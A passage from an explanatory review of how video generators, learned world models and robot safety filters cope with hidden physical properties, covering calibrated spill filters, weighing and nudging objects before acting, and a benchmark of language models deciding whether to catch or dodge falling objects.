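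On a scale from 0 to 100, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is at a distance of 20 from a fair one. The generators' average distance was 31.2, with Nvidia's Cosmos 3 the best at 20.5 and Alibaba's HappyHorse the worst at 43.1. Chance alone can't explain an average this high. Even perfect generators would show some distance after 50 tries, but their average stayed below 9.22 in 99% of simulations.

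Labelling errors can't account for all of the distance either. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the outcomes, and its label differed from the human one in 18.7% of the videos that both marked as clear. Mislabelling that share of videos can change the distance by at most 18.7, so at least 12.5 would remain. For the other 25 scenes, Pu and colleagues can list the possible outcomes but not their odds, and the generators produced between 42% and 72% of those outcomes on average.

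*Introducing CaliBench* (Sadeghi, 2026) reports a similar test by the world-model company Odyssey, with six generators, nine scenes and 32 videos for each. Most generators concentrated on a few outcomes, and Google's Veo 3.1 rolled the same face of a die every time. Sadeghi points out that a simulator like this would hide the rare accidents that developers of driverless cars and robots use simulation to find. But if an accident happens in 1% of cases, even a perfectly calibrated generator would show none in 50 videos about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

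Both tests concern visible sources of chance, and Pu and colleagues deliberately left out scenes whose outcome depends on hidden starting conditions. But the same requirement applies to hidden properties. Given one picture of a closed box, a calibrated generator should show it sliding easily in some videos and hardly moving in others, in proportion to how often such boxes are empty or full. The generators in WorldBench tend to make every liquid behave like an average one, which suggests that current models would fail this test too.

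### Why good readouts sit beside wrong videos

Esmati and colleagues attribute the physical signal to the exact path from noise to video. When they ran Wan backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise reproduced the original video with mild loss, but probe accuracy dropped from 82% to 57%. They conclude that a generator needs fewer steps to make a video look right than to compute its physics. If so, videos made in more steps should obey physics better. They measured how probe accuracy changed with the number of steps, but did not test whether the generated videos obeyed physics better.

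The results of Kneifl and colleagues count against this explanation. They added random noise directly to each clip, which takes the network off the path, and still read speed and gravity accurately. The two studies used different models and quantities, but the drop at 20 steps may have a simpler cause. A generator is trained on real videos mixed with fresh random noise. A coarse backward run accumulates errors and may give the network inputs unlike any in its training.

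Kneifl and colleagues suggest two other reasons. First, developers don't train generators specifically to obey physics, so failures may come from the mix of training videos or from the way the prompt and first frame guide the model. Second, the study's probes read only states, such as a ball's speed, and didn't test whether the model applies the laws that connect one state to the next.

The probing method suggests a further reason. In both studies the network receives the whole real clip with noise added, so the probes measure how well it detects motion that is already there. When it generates a video, it has to produce the motion itself. Kneifl and colleagues found that patches from before a collision contain information about the balls' speed afterwards, but this may not be prediction, because every patch can draw on the entire clip, including the later frames. Replacing the later frames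 with pure noise and then probing the early patches would show whether the network can predict the collision.

A model may record a quantity accurately without using it in its predictions, as PokeWorld showed for drag, so Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the generators use what the probes find. They took clips in which the generated ball rolled to the left and pushed the activations towards the probe's direction for "right". This reversed the ball's motion more often than prompting for rightward motion, which worked for 30% of the clips in Wan, 4% in Open-Sora and 1.7% in CogVideoX. Pushing towards "left" reversed none. All three generators therefore use the recorded direction of motion. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities, so nobody knows whether the generators use gravity, which the probes read well.

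In a broader intervention, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time while the generator made a video, then used their probes to score how implausible the result looked. Noise in early blocks had the largest effect in Wan and CogVideoX, although the signal is easiest to read in much later blocks. This is weak evidence about physics in particular, because noise in an early block disturbs every block after it, and the scores come from the same kind of probe whose meaning is in question.

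Pu and colleagues used falling pencils to test how the mix of training clips affects a video generator. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and one leaning left should always fall left. Wan 2.2 made the leaning pencil fall left in only 59% of the readable videos, although the lean is visible in the starting picture. Pu and colleagues then trained five versions of the model further on clips of falling pencils, with the share falling left ranging from 0% to 100%. When 20% of the clips showed a pencil falling left, results for the upright pencil were about as accurate as before, but the leaning one fell left only half the time. When 80% did, the leaning pencil always fell left, but so did 98% of the upright ones.

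The training mix affects what a generator shows, but in this test it shifted the odds for both pencils together, and none of the five versions learned that the outcome depends on the lean. The test covered one model and one kind of event, with little extra training. A larger set of clips that paired each starting angle with its own outcomes might still teach the model this connection.

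## A robot pouring from a bottle that may be empty

Unlike the video generators, a robot has to act on its predictions. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set up a task in which the right action depends on a hidden property. A robot arm holds an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty, and tilting it spills rice on the table only if it is full. They tested a safety filter that used only a camera and one that also used a touch sensor. After calibration, each filter let through about one spill in seven, but the camera-only filter also stopped the robot from tilting most of the empty bottles. They first posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised it.

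### How the filter decides

The arm's movements come from a diffusion policy, a controller that generates short sequences of commands in the way a video diffusion model generates frames. Kim and colleagues placed the filter between this policy and the arm. For each proposed movement, the system goes through five steps:

1. The policy proposes 16 commands, enough for about one second of movement.
2. DINOv3, a pretrained image network, turns the camera picture into 196 lists of numbers, one for each patch. In the version with touch, another network does the same for a GelSight sensor, a soft pad that records images of how its surface deforms.
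3. The world model combines the last three time steps with the arm's position and the proposed commands, and predicts representations of the scene at eight moments during the movement.
4. A failure classifier, a small network trained to recognise spills, turns each prediction into a spill probability. The filter keeps the highest of the eight.
5. If that probability is below a threshold ε, the arm carries out the first eight commands and the cycle starts again. Otherwise the arm holds still.

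Kim and colleagues counted a spill when more than five grains of rice landed on the table. They trained the failure classifier on the world model's predictions instead of real frames, because the classifier receives only predictions when the robot runs. The camera-only version uses the same network with zeros in place of the touch data. A heavy bottle deforms the touch sensor's pad more than a light one, so the sensor can show whether the bottle contains rice before the robot tilts it.

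### Spills that the camera-only model missed

To test the predictions, Kim and colleagues let the policy tilt a full bottle 50 times and checked the spill probability each model assigned to the commands that caused the spill. The camera-only model assigned a probability under 0.2 to more than half of these action sequences, while the model with touch did so for only one.

The camera-only model's internal state is good enough to detect a spill once rice is on the table, but not to predict one. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap.

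This gap barely shows in an ordinary accuracy score. On one-second predictions, the camera-only model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991, where 1 means no errors. Judging by the published breakdown, the two models disagreed on fewer than 1% of the sequences, and on those the model with touch was right about three times as often. Most sequences are presumably easy because the bottle is either still upright or already spilling. The robot needs the prediction for the few in between, which hardly affect the score.

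### A pan of wax that is hotter than it looks

In the companion task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. An ordinary camera shows that the wax has melted but not how hot it is, while an infrared camera shows the heat directly. Kim and colleagues call this problem an estimation gap, because the model's internal state isn't enough to tell whether the current situation is safe.

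Holding still is no use as a fallback in this task, since the pan keeps heating. The filter therefore has to learn a rescue as well as a warning. Kim and colleagues used a latent safety filter, a method that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had used to keep a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. A classifier gives each internal state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure and positive otherwise. The system then practises inside the world model's predictions and learns a value V for each state. Leaving out a discount factor, the value satisfies

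V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where the maximum runs over the available actions and z′ is the state that an action leads to. A state is only as good as its own score or the best state it can still reach, whichever is lower. A negative value means that the model expects failure whatever the arm does. The fallback is the action with the highest value, and it takes over when the planned action would lead to a state whose value is at or below a small threshold.

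A simulated version of the task shows how this goes wrong without the right sensor. A vehicle heats up on a round hot plate, but the simulated camera shows it as burnt only after it leaves. Every state on the plate therefore gets a positive score, however hot the vehicle is, while driving off can lead to a negative one. Under the formula, the best action is to stay on the plate, and the trained fallback stayed there. With infrared images added, the fallback drove the vehicle off the plate before it overheated.

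The real arm behaved similarly. With the camera alone, the fallback lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With infrared images as well, it lifted the pan every time. The camera-only filter usually intervened in time, but its fallback action then left the pan on the plate. On average, it took over when the wax had an infrared brightness of 0.59, well below the 0.75 that counted as overheated.

To reveal an estimation gap before anyone builds a filter, Kim and colleagues proposed measuring normalised mutual information, the share of the initial uncertainty about the safe or unsafe label that the images remove. The camera images removed about 22% of the uncertainty, and both kinds of image together removed 85%. Accuracy makes the difference look smaller, because most moments are safe and guessing "safe" is usually right. A linear probe on the camera images labelled 87% of the moments correctly,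 and a probe on both kinds of image labelled 98% correctly.

### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

One remedy is to use the infrared camera only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary ones. Its fallback lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Tan and colleagues found something similar with a simulated finger, where a model trained to predict touch stored information about stiffness without receiving touch as input.

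The extra training did not make the temperature visible, and the third model's camera input still removed only about 15% of the uncertainty about safety. As a result, its filter took over at very uneven brightness levels, averaging 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with a working infrared camera took over at an average of 0.70, close to the limit of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.07. With the third filter, a pan would never burn but would often come off the heat too early.

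The model could learn to lift the pan because lifting reduces the danger at any temperature. Tilting the bottle, however, is harmless or harmful depending on its contents. Training with touch might teach a camera-only model that full bottles spill, but the model still couldn't identify the full ones.

### When to pour

When the contents are uncertain, the choice depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that pouring causes a spill. Count a needless refusal as 1 and a spill as C. Pouring then costs pC on average, and refusing costs 1 − p, because a refusal is needless only if the bottle would not have spilled. The robot should pour only if pC < 1 − p, which gives

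p < 1/(C + 1).

If a spill is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the robot should pour only when the spill probability is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. If there is an even chance that the bottle is full and the robot has no other evidence, the expected harm is 0.5 × 20 = 10 from pouring and 0.5 from refusing, counting a needless refusal as 1. The robot should refuse, although half of its refusals will be needless.

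Checking first can reduce that loss. Suppose the robot can weigh the bottle, and the reading is equally reliable for full and empty bottles. The value of the check is how far it lowers the average loss below 0.5.

| Reading is right | Chance of a spill after an "empty" reading | Best plan | Average cost | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | Always refuse | 0.50 | – |
| 95% | 5% | Always refuse | 0.50 | 0 |
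| 98% | 2% | Pour after "empty" | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 1% | Pour after "empty" | 0.105 | 0.395 |
| 100% | 0% | Pour after "empty" | 0 | 0.50 |

A check that is right 95% of the time would not change the robot's decision. Even after an "empty" reading, the remaining 5% risk is above the 4.8% limit for pouring, so the robot would refuse whatever the reading. Even a perfect check would save at most half the loss from a needless refusal, so the robot should not spend more time or effort on it than that.

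The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. The camera-only model gave some full bottles a spill probability below 2%, so a robot relying on those figures would have poured.

### A threshold set from 50 recorded spills

Because the model's probabilities were unreliable, Kim and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration, which uses past cases instead of taking the probabilities at face value. They chose a false-safe rate of at most 12%, meaning that the filter should let through no more than 12% of the action sequences that lead to a spill. They then sorted the predicted spill probabilities for the 50 recorded spills and set ε to the sixth smallest.

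A counting argument explains the choice of the sixth smallest value. If a new spill comes from the same conditions as the 50 old ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It therefore falls below the sixth smallest old value with probability 6/51, or 11.8%. This holds however bad the model's probabilities are. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch. It was only 0.02 for the camera-only model, because that model had given very low probabilities to several real spills.

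Kim and colleagues then ran each calibrated filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

| Filter | Poured from a full bottle | Refused an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 (14%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 (14%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The 14% is slightly above the 12% target, but with 50 trials the difference is well within chance. Calibration kept both models close to the target, though the poorer model refused more often. The camera-only filter poured from 18% of the empty bottles and 14% of the full ones, so its decisions barely depended on the contents. With touch, the filter poured from 60% of the empty bottles and 14% of the full ones.

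The calibrated filters also look worse when spills are weighted more heavily than needless refusals. Suppose pouring would cause a spill for half the bottles, and a spill is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal. Measured in needless refusals, the camera-only filter's average loss per bottle is 0.5 × 0.14 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 1.81, and the loss for the filter with touch is 1.60. A robot that never pours has a loss of only 0.50. At these error rates, the filter with touch does better than never pouring only if a spill is less than about 4.3 times as bad as a needless refusal. For the camera-only filter, that limit is about 1.3.

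The 12% limit is therefore too loose if one spill is as bad as 20 refusals. To be worth using in that case, the filter with touch would have to let through fewer than 3% of spills while still pouring from 60% of the empty bottles. Stricter limits also need more recorded failures. With 50 recorded spills, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%, and a limit of one in a thousand would take 999 spills. Recording that many is feasible with rice on a table, but not with most accidents.

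### What the guarantee assumes

The counting argument requires the old spills and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Fifty spills from one bottle with one policy give no guarantee about a taller bottle, a different grain or an updated policy.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration spills. By the same ranking argument, a threshold based on one set of 50 spills has a true false-safe rate that averages 11.8%, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. A team that calibrates once could easily end up with a rate of 7% or 17% and wouldn't know which.

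A filter can also meet the limit overall but exceed it for one kind of failure. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball that a planner steers through a maze with one extra block in a random place. They calibrated a filter on the planner's world model to accept at most 2% of the actions that lead to a collision. It accepted 1.8% of them overall, but 15.3% of those that led to a collision with the block. The walls stay in the same place and are easy to learn, so the filter's low error rate on them offset its higher error rate on the block.

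The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model's encoder had discarded it. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action, in which only the position of the block decided whether the action was safe. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair. They also trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone, without changing the planner. A filter using this encoder got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs and let through 2.9% of the block collisions. It rejected 16.1% of the safe actions, down from 30.2%, and the planner reached 72% of its goals, up from 39%. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training hardly helped. These results come from one maze and one world model.

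Mootz and colleagues also proved a minimum share of safe actions that a filter must refuse when its representation is poor. They group similar internal states and actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. To block every recorded failure, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe actions in it. The filter must therefore refuse at least the share of safe actions that lie in those cells. If a model represents full and empty bottles identically, that share is 100%. A separate encoder could recover the block because it was visible in the picture, but no encoder can recover rice from a picture of an opaque bottle.

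Calibration also doesn't limit the number of refusals. In the maze, lowering the permitted share of accepted collisions from 10% to 2% and then to 0.2% raised the share of refused safe actions from 10.5% to 30.2% and then to 66.8%.

A refusal protects the robot only if the fallback is safe. Holding still is safe with an upright bottle but not with a pan over a hot plate. A better threshold would not have saved the wax, because the camera-only fallback chose the wrong action after it took over.

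### Filters that respond to uncertainty

Other filters are designed to detect when the world model itself is unreliable. A latent safety filter can confidently classify an unfamiliar and dangerous situation as safe. To address this, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use several predictors to forecast the next state and measure how much the forecasts disagree. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, which they also set by conformal calibration, the filter treats the state as a failure and learns to avoid it.

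Some newer filters adjust while the robot runs. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted internal state with the state computed after the next observation. From these errors it builds a set of plausible deviations and uses the lowest safety value in the set, so it becomes more cautious after bad predictions. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) leaves the value function unchanged and adjusts the threshold at which the fallback takes over. According to Mootz and colleagues, such methods limit the average error rate over a long run. A robot could therefore still make several mistakes close together.

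None of these filters solves the problem of the opaque bottle. Disagreement between predictors is a sign that the training data did not cover a situation, but full and empty bottles can both be common in the data. Predictors trained on the same camera images would then make the same misleading forecast. Prediction errors come too late, because a full bottle and an empty one look the same on camera until the rice starts to fall. The robot needs new evidence about the bottle before tilting it.

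### Weighing before choosing

Lifting an object is the simplest way to get that evidence. In *PhysCaP*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a robot arm to put the only empty one of four drink cans on a tray. Their system uses a multimodal language model to write the robot's program, and adds a function that weighs whatever the gripper holds. The arm records the torque in its joints with the gripper empty and again with the object in it. For an arm with a single joint, an object of mass m at horizontal distance r from the joint adds a torque of mgr, so the mass is the extra torque divided by gr. Lin and colleagues apply the same relation to an arm with six joints, without a touch sensor.

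On five objects weighing between 13 g and 963 g, this method had an average error of 38 g, compared with 152 g for a language model that estimated the mass from a picture. Giving the language model the torque readings, the object's name or both did not significantly improve its estimates, and its average error was between 135 g and 217 g. It could not turn the torque readings into an accurate mass, although a one-line formula could. The empty can weighed 193 g less than the lightest full one, so the formula was accurate enough to tell them apart but the language model was not.

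The system also chose which cans to lift. Two were visibly sealed and two were open with a straw. By skipping the sealed ones, the robot needed 2 lifts per trial instead of 4 and took 257 seconds instead of 397. Appearance was a reliable guide here because a sealed can is almost never empty, and the robot still weighed the open cans, whose appearance didn't show whether they were empty.

Lin and colleagues compared their system with three policies that turn images directly into movements, using a simulated version of the task with one empty cup and three full ones. Their system succeeded in 78% of 50 trials. The policies succeeded in 0%, 4% and 23%, no better than the 25% expected from picking a cup at random. Because the simulator reported the true mass after a proper lift, the trials tested whether a robot checks a cup's weight but not how accurately it measures it. *IMBench* (2026), a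 benchmark for robot manipulation, includes a similar task with identical-looking cubes of 50, 100 and 200 g. The robot has to weigh each cube before sorting, because a single wrong placement ends the trial.

This method would work well for the rice bottle. Suppose the rice weighs 300 g, the robot sets the threshold at 150 g, and the weighing errors follow a bell curve with the spread that Lin and colleagues measured. The robot would then misjudge fewer than one bottle in a thousand. At a cost ratio of 20, the average cost per bottle would drop from 0.50 to about 0.01. The robot could still mistake a bottle with only a spoonful of rice left for an empty one and spill the rice, and Kim and colleagues tested no such bottle.

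### Nudging before pushing

Objects on the floor are often too heavy to lift. In *Nudge Before You Push* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), closed boxes block the route of a four-legged patrol robot with an arm. The robot may push boxes of up to 3 kg aside, but must walk around heavier ones or call a person. It first nudges the box for about a second, and a network estimates the mass from the force at the fingertip.

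Two rules then decide what to do. If p is the probability that the box is over the limit, pushing is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)·push + p·(failed attempt + detour) < detour,

where each word stands for the time that option takes. If a push takes 10 seconds, a detour 20 and a failed attempt 6, the robot should push whenever p is below 62.5%. This is far more lenient than the 1/21 for the bottle, because the rule counts only lost time and no damage. Li and colleagues therefore add a fixed condition: the estimated mass must not exceed 3 kg, however much time a push would save.

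The other rule decides whether the nudge is worth making at all. It is if

(chance that the box is light) × (time saved by pushing) × (expected number of visits) > (time for the nudge).

A nudge takes 7.4 seconds in the simulation. If half the boxes are light and pushing a light one saves 10 seconds, a nudge saves an expected 5 seconds on a single visit, which is less time than it takes. But the robot patrols the same route repeatedly and remembers its estimates. With a 30% chance that someone replaces the box between patrols, the robot can use the estimate from one nudge for about 3.3 visits on average, saving an expected 16.7 seconds.

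Li and colleagues simulated ten patrols in each of 300 layouts. The table shows the share of too-heavy boxes that the robot decided to push, and how much walking it saved compared with always going around.

| Method | Too-heavy boxes pushed | Walking saved |
|---|---|---|
| Push without checking | 55.5% | 5.6% |
| Nudge, colour and depth camera only | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Nudge, camera and touch | 2.9% | 6.1% |
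| Two nudges that must agree | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| True mass known | 0% | 6.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the nudge rather than the touch sensor. Once the robot makes the box move, camera images alone are enough to identify most of the heavy boxes.

The real robot did less well. It nudged two unfamiliar, identical-looking boxes of 1.47 kg and 5.30 kg, and a simple force threshold gave the right decision in 15 of 20 trials. On plastic, the robot approved the heavy box twice, and on carpet it rejected the light box three times. A slippery floor makes a heavy box feel light, because a slow push can't separate friction from mass. A separate threshold for each floor would have given 19 correct decisions, though Li and colleagues fitted those thresholds to the same 20 trials.

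Disagreement between two nudges can serve as a warning. In recordings from the real robot, a calibrated threshold on the average of two nudges approved 8 of 47 heavy boxes. When Li and colleagues accepted a verdict only if both nudges agreed, it approved 1 of 33, but 55 of all 262 cases stayed undecided. In those cases the robot has to take a detour or call for help, so the added safety again comes with more refusals.

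A robot can tell friction from mass with a single firm push, because the jolt at first contact depends on mass and the steady slide afterwards depends on friction. *PhyPush* estimates both from the gripper's speed alone, and was tested on 47 combinations of objects, loads and surfaces without retraining on real data. In simulation, its normalised error for mass rose from 0.024 to 0.146 when objects were heavier or rougher than those in training, so a test push can fail on the unusual objects for which the robot needs it.

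The check also has to be safe. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of robots that act to see more, points out that an interaction may damage an object or leave it in a state the robot cannot undo. In a simulated example, Thorpe and colleagues let a robot pour an unknown liquid with a fixed test movement. They infer the liquid's viscosity from how fast the receiving glass fills, how much stays behind and how much spills, and then plan the real pour. This works when the robot pours into a glass and a few spilled drops are acceptable. Over a bare table, a test pour from a full bottle would cause the spill the check is meant to prevent, whereas lifting the bottle without tilting it is harmless whether it is full or empty.

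## Objects whose looks contradict their weight

A robot can weigh a can it is holding, but if the can is falling off a shelf, the robot has only its cameras to go by and a fraction of a second to catch it or get out of the way. *ReactHuman* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tests seven multimodal language models on this kind of decision in simulated homes. The models broke a safety rule on 35.9% of the hazards they should have dodged. The tests included disguised objects, such as foam ceiling panels that look heavy and solid-steel cans that look light, and the models treated them according to their looks. Li and colleagues conclude that such models never use an object's motion to correct their impression of its weight. But in most of the simulated events, light and heavy objects move identically, so the motion often gave the models no information about weight.

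### From 0.6 seconds of video to a movement

Each scene runs in five steps:

1. An object starts to fall, slide, roll, topple or swing towards a standing figure.
2. After about 0.6 seconds the simulation stops, and the model receives the frames from up to three cameras: the figure's own view, a close-up and a view from above.
3. The model writes a plan, which consists of its intent, its confidence, a walking command and a series of hand positions.
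4. A fixed rule classifies the plan. Walking towards the object and reaching for it is a catch, moving clear is a dodge, and staying put is no action.
5. The simulation resumes and a simulated humanoid robot carries out the plan, while a separate controller keeps it balanced.

The rule scores only the planned movement, so a model gets no credit for naming the right action if it plans a different one. The pause lets a slow model think longer without penalty, but a real robot would have no such pause. A cup that falls from a 90 cm counter lands in 0.43 seconds, so the robot would have to see, decide and move in less time than these models get to watch.

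A language model picks each scene's event, object and room from a short description, such as a pan sliding off a counter while someone cooks, but it sets no numbers. A random generator draws the starting position and speed, friction, bounciness, lighting and camera angles, and a physics engine then simulates the scene at 240 steps per second. The same seed always produces an identical scene.

The object's listed properties and motion determine the correct action. The robot should catch light, harmless objects that it can grasp, and dodge anything sharp, hot, heavy, fast or likely to shatter. It should do nothing only if the event can't reach it. Li and colleagues tested 306 scenes, 18 from each of 17 families of event. The correct action is to catch in 141 scenes, dodge in 156 and do nothing in 9. These labels reflect their own view of a sensible reaction, since they didn't test people, and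 some are debatable. Their opening example of a good human reaction is catching a slipping plate, but a china plate can shatter, so by their rule the robot should probably dodge it.

Five scores measure the quality of the plans. Action accuracy is the share of plans with the right action. The safety score counts a plan as unsafe if it is unreadable, catches a dangerous object, does nothing while there is danger, or fails to dodge when it should. A third score uses keywords to check whether the stated intent fits the correct action. The other two measure how far the hand ends up from the point where the object arrives, and how close it gets on the way. None of the scores uses the model's stated confidence, so the results don't show whether the models are calibrated.

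### A safety score that favours retreat

The table shows the main results, with a row added for a robot that dodges in every scene.

| Model | Right action | No safety rule broken | Hand's final distance from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 63.7% | 86.3% | 1.23 m |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 62.4% | 88.2% | 1.26 m |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Alibaba) | 56.4% | 87.2% | 1.25 m |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (Alibaba) | 54.9% | 83.0% | 1.20 m |
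| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 50.7% | 64.7% | 1.07 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 48.7% | 78.1% | 1.28 m |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 40.9% | 78.2% | 1.30 m |
| Average | 54.0% | 80.8% | 1.23 m |
| Always dodge | 51.0% | 100% | – |

A robot that always dodges is right in 156 of the 306 scenes and can't break a safety rule, because the rules penalise only catching, standing still and unreadable answers. This robot beats three of the seven models on accuracy and all seven on safety. The safety score therefore partly measures how readily a model dodges.

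Six of the seven models leaned towards retreat and were much better on dodge scenes than on catch scenes. The seventh, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 67% of the catch scenes but only 34% of the dodge scenes, which explains why it has the lowest safety score. No model was good at both. Li and colleagues describe each model's bias as a fixed disposition across scenes.

On the dodge scenes, the seven models together made 392 mistakes. In 253 the robot stood still, and in the other 139 it went for the object. Thrown objects were the hardest to dodge, with a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 91.3% for falling ceiling fixtures.

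Even when the models correctly chose to catch an object, the hand ended a median of 0.48 m from it, and 89% of the misses fell short. In about half of these cases, the robot stood more than 0.8 m away, beyond the reach of its arm, because the plan moved the hands but not the feet. A majority vote of all seven models scored 62.1%, slightly below GPT-5.5 alone.

### Slow hazards and larger models

In 12 of the 17 families, the object's speed varies over four levels while everything else stays the same. At the slowest level, the robot stood still in 42% of decisions and accuracy was 38.1%. At the other three levels, it stood still in about 21% of decisions and accuracy was 47% to 54%. The mix of actions hardly changed from normal speed to very fast. Li and colleagues conclude that the models detect whether something moves but not how fast.

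That description fits the three faster levels, but the slow scenes are harder to interpret because standing still may reflect a reasonable guess about friction. An object that slides at half the speed travels a quarter as far before it stops, so a slow object on a table often never reaches the edge. ReactHuman's scene generator makes ramps steep enough that slow objects do reach the edge, but the models aren't told this. A slow hazard also leaves time to look again before acting. In one scene, a slow ball arrives a full second after the video stops, and six of the seven models did nothing. A robot that could look again might wait and still catch the ball, but ReactHuman allows only one decision.

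Li and colleagues also report that neither accuracy nor safety improves with model size. Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, came second on accuracy and first on safety, ahead of much larger models. But models from different companies differ in more than size. In the only comparison within one family, the larger Qwen3-VL model scored 1.5 points higher than the smaller one on accuracy and 4.2 points higher on safety. Each score has a standard error of two to three points, so the results show no clear benefit of size but don't rule out a modest one.

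### What the disguised objects show

Fourteen of the library's 82 objects look heavier or lighter than they are. The foam anvil, the foam mirror and the hollow door look heavy but weigh little, while the steel apple, the tennis ball with a lead core and the solid-steel can look light but hit hard. Forty of the 306 scenes contain such an object, and no model questioned an object's material or weight in any of the seven models' 280 decisions on those scenes. The models dodged the foam ceiling panels in 49 of 56 decisions, about as often as they dodged other ceiling fixtures. They reached for the steel cans in 39% of decisions, the same rate as for light cans.

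Li and colleagues argue that the disguise affects only appearance, and that a model could recover the true weight from how the object moves in the early frames. Whether it could depends on the kind of event. Without air, every object falls at the same rate, and Li and colleagues describe a rigid-body simulation with no mention of air resistance. A foam panel and a stone panel of the same shape would then look the same in every frame until they touch something. Most of the other events hide weight too:

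| Event | What determines the motion | Does weight show? |
|---|---|---|
| Falling or flying through the air | Gravity and the starting velocity | No |
| Sliding | Friction and slope | No |
| Rolling, toppling or swinging freely | Shape and how the mass is spread out | No, though a hollow object may move differently from a solid one |
| Bouncing off the floor | Bounciness | Only if bounciness gives away the material |
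| Hitting another object | Mass ratio and bounciness | Yes, if the collision happens before the video stops |

Toppling is the least obvious case, since a heavy wardrobe seems bound to come down harder than a light one. It does land harder, but it doesn't fall faster. Suppose the object's centre of mass is a distance r from the edge it tips over and the object leans at an angle θ. Gravity turns it with a torque of mgr·sin θ, and its resistance to turning is k·m·r², where k depends only on shape. The angular acceleration is therefore

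mgr·sin θ/(k·m·r²) = g·sin θ/(k·r),

and the mass cancels, as it does for a sliding block.

In a real room, air resistance would help reveal an object's weight. In 0.6 seconds, a ceiling panel 60 cm square and 2 cm thick, falling flat, drops about 1.1 m if it is light foam (25 kg/m³, 180 g) and about 1.7 m if it is mineral board (700 kg/m³, 5 kg). A careful observer could see that difference, but it disappears in a simulation without air.

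An object's weight can show in its simulated motion when it collides with something. Suppose a 350 g ball hits a standing can at 1 m/s in an elastic collision. A full drink can of the same weight moves off at 1 m/s, while a can of solid steel, which weighs about 2.6 kg, moves off at 0.24 m/s. This works only if the colliding objects differ in weight, because collisions reveal only the ratio of their masses. In a collapsing stack of only steel cans, the cans push each other around just as ordinary cans would.

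Li and colleagues don't break the 40 scenes down by family, so their results don't show how many contain a useful collision. A falling ceiling panel probably touches nothing before it lands. In such scenes, a model that ignores motion and a model that uses it perfectly would both have to judge weight by the object's looks alone. The fact that the models didn't mention weight is also weak evidence, because the plan had to state an intent, not an estimate of the object's mass.

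These models do seem to learn from motion sometimes. In the Physion++ test described earlier, GPT-5.5 missed the evidence in most matched pairs, but when it gave different answers to the two videos, it usually had them the right way round.

The claim is easy to check because every scene is reproducible. Someone could run each disguised scene twice, once with the object's true weight and once with the weight its looks suggest, and compare the frames. If the frames are identical, the scene tests only expectations. Letting each disguised object bump into something familiar before the video stops would provide the missing evidence of its weight.

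### Dodging foam and catching steel

Without evidence from motion, the robot has to compare the consequences of each possible mistake. If it dodges a foam panel, it takes an unnecessary step and the panel lands harmlessly on the floor. ReactHuman scores this as a wrong action but not as a safety violation. Even a robot that correctly identified the panel as foam would gain little by catching it.

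Catching a solid-steel can is much worse. After falling 1 m, it has about 25 J of kinetic energy, compared with 3.4 J for a full drink can. Stopping it within 10 cm takes an average force of about 280 N, compared with 38 N for the full can. The larger force could damage the hand or throw the robot off balance.

The expected-cost rule from the pouring example leads to different actions for the two objects, although the robot can't see the weight of either. If an injury is 20 times as bad as a needless dodge, the robot should catch an object only when the chance of danger is below about 4.8%. Something that looks like a heavy ceiling panel is heavy far more often than that, so the models that dodged the foam were right. Reaching for a drink can is also sensible, even though it turns out badly in this test. Drink cans are almost never solid steel, but if one in ten were, the robot should leave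 all cans alone.

Relying on appearance is a mistake only when better evidence is available or when the robot's surroundings differ from the ones its expectations came from. The second condition matters for safety. A robot that trusts appearances takes needless precautions in a film studio full of foam props, but it gets hurt in a workshop where steel castings look like plastic parts. Watching a casting fall freely for 0.6 seconds would not reveal its weight.

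### Learning altered physics from examples

A fairer test gives the model evidence that contradicts its expectations. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) did this in *InPhyRe Discovers* with simulated collisions between cubes, cylinders and spheres. In most of their scenarios, the collisions break the laws of physics. For example, an object hits another of equal mass and continues at full speed. A model is unlikely to have seen this in training, so it has to infer the new rule from the examples it is given.

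A model receives three example videos, each with a question and its answer. It then sees the first frame of a new video and chooses one of four predictions about the collision. Sreekumar and Boddeti compare its score on these collisions with its score on similar ones that obey the real laws.

One scenario is about weight and keeps the real laws. A large, light object hits a small and much heavier one and bounces off. The question states which object has more mass, and the examples show what happens. Averaging the published scores of the 13 open models gives this comparison:

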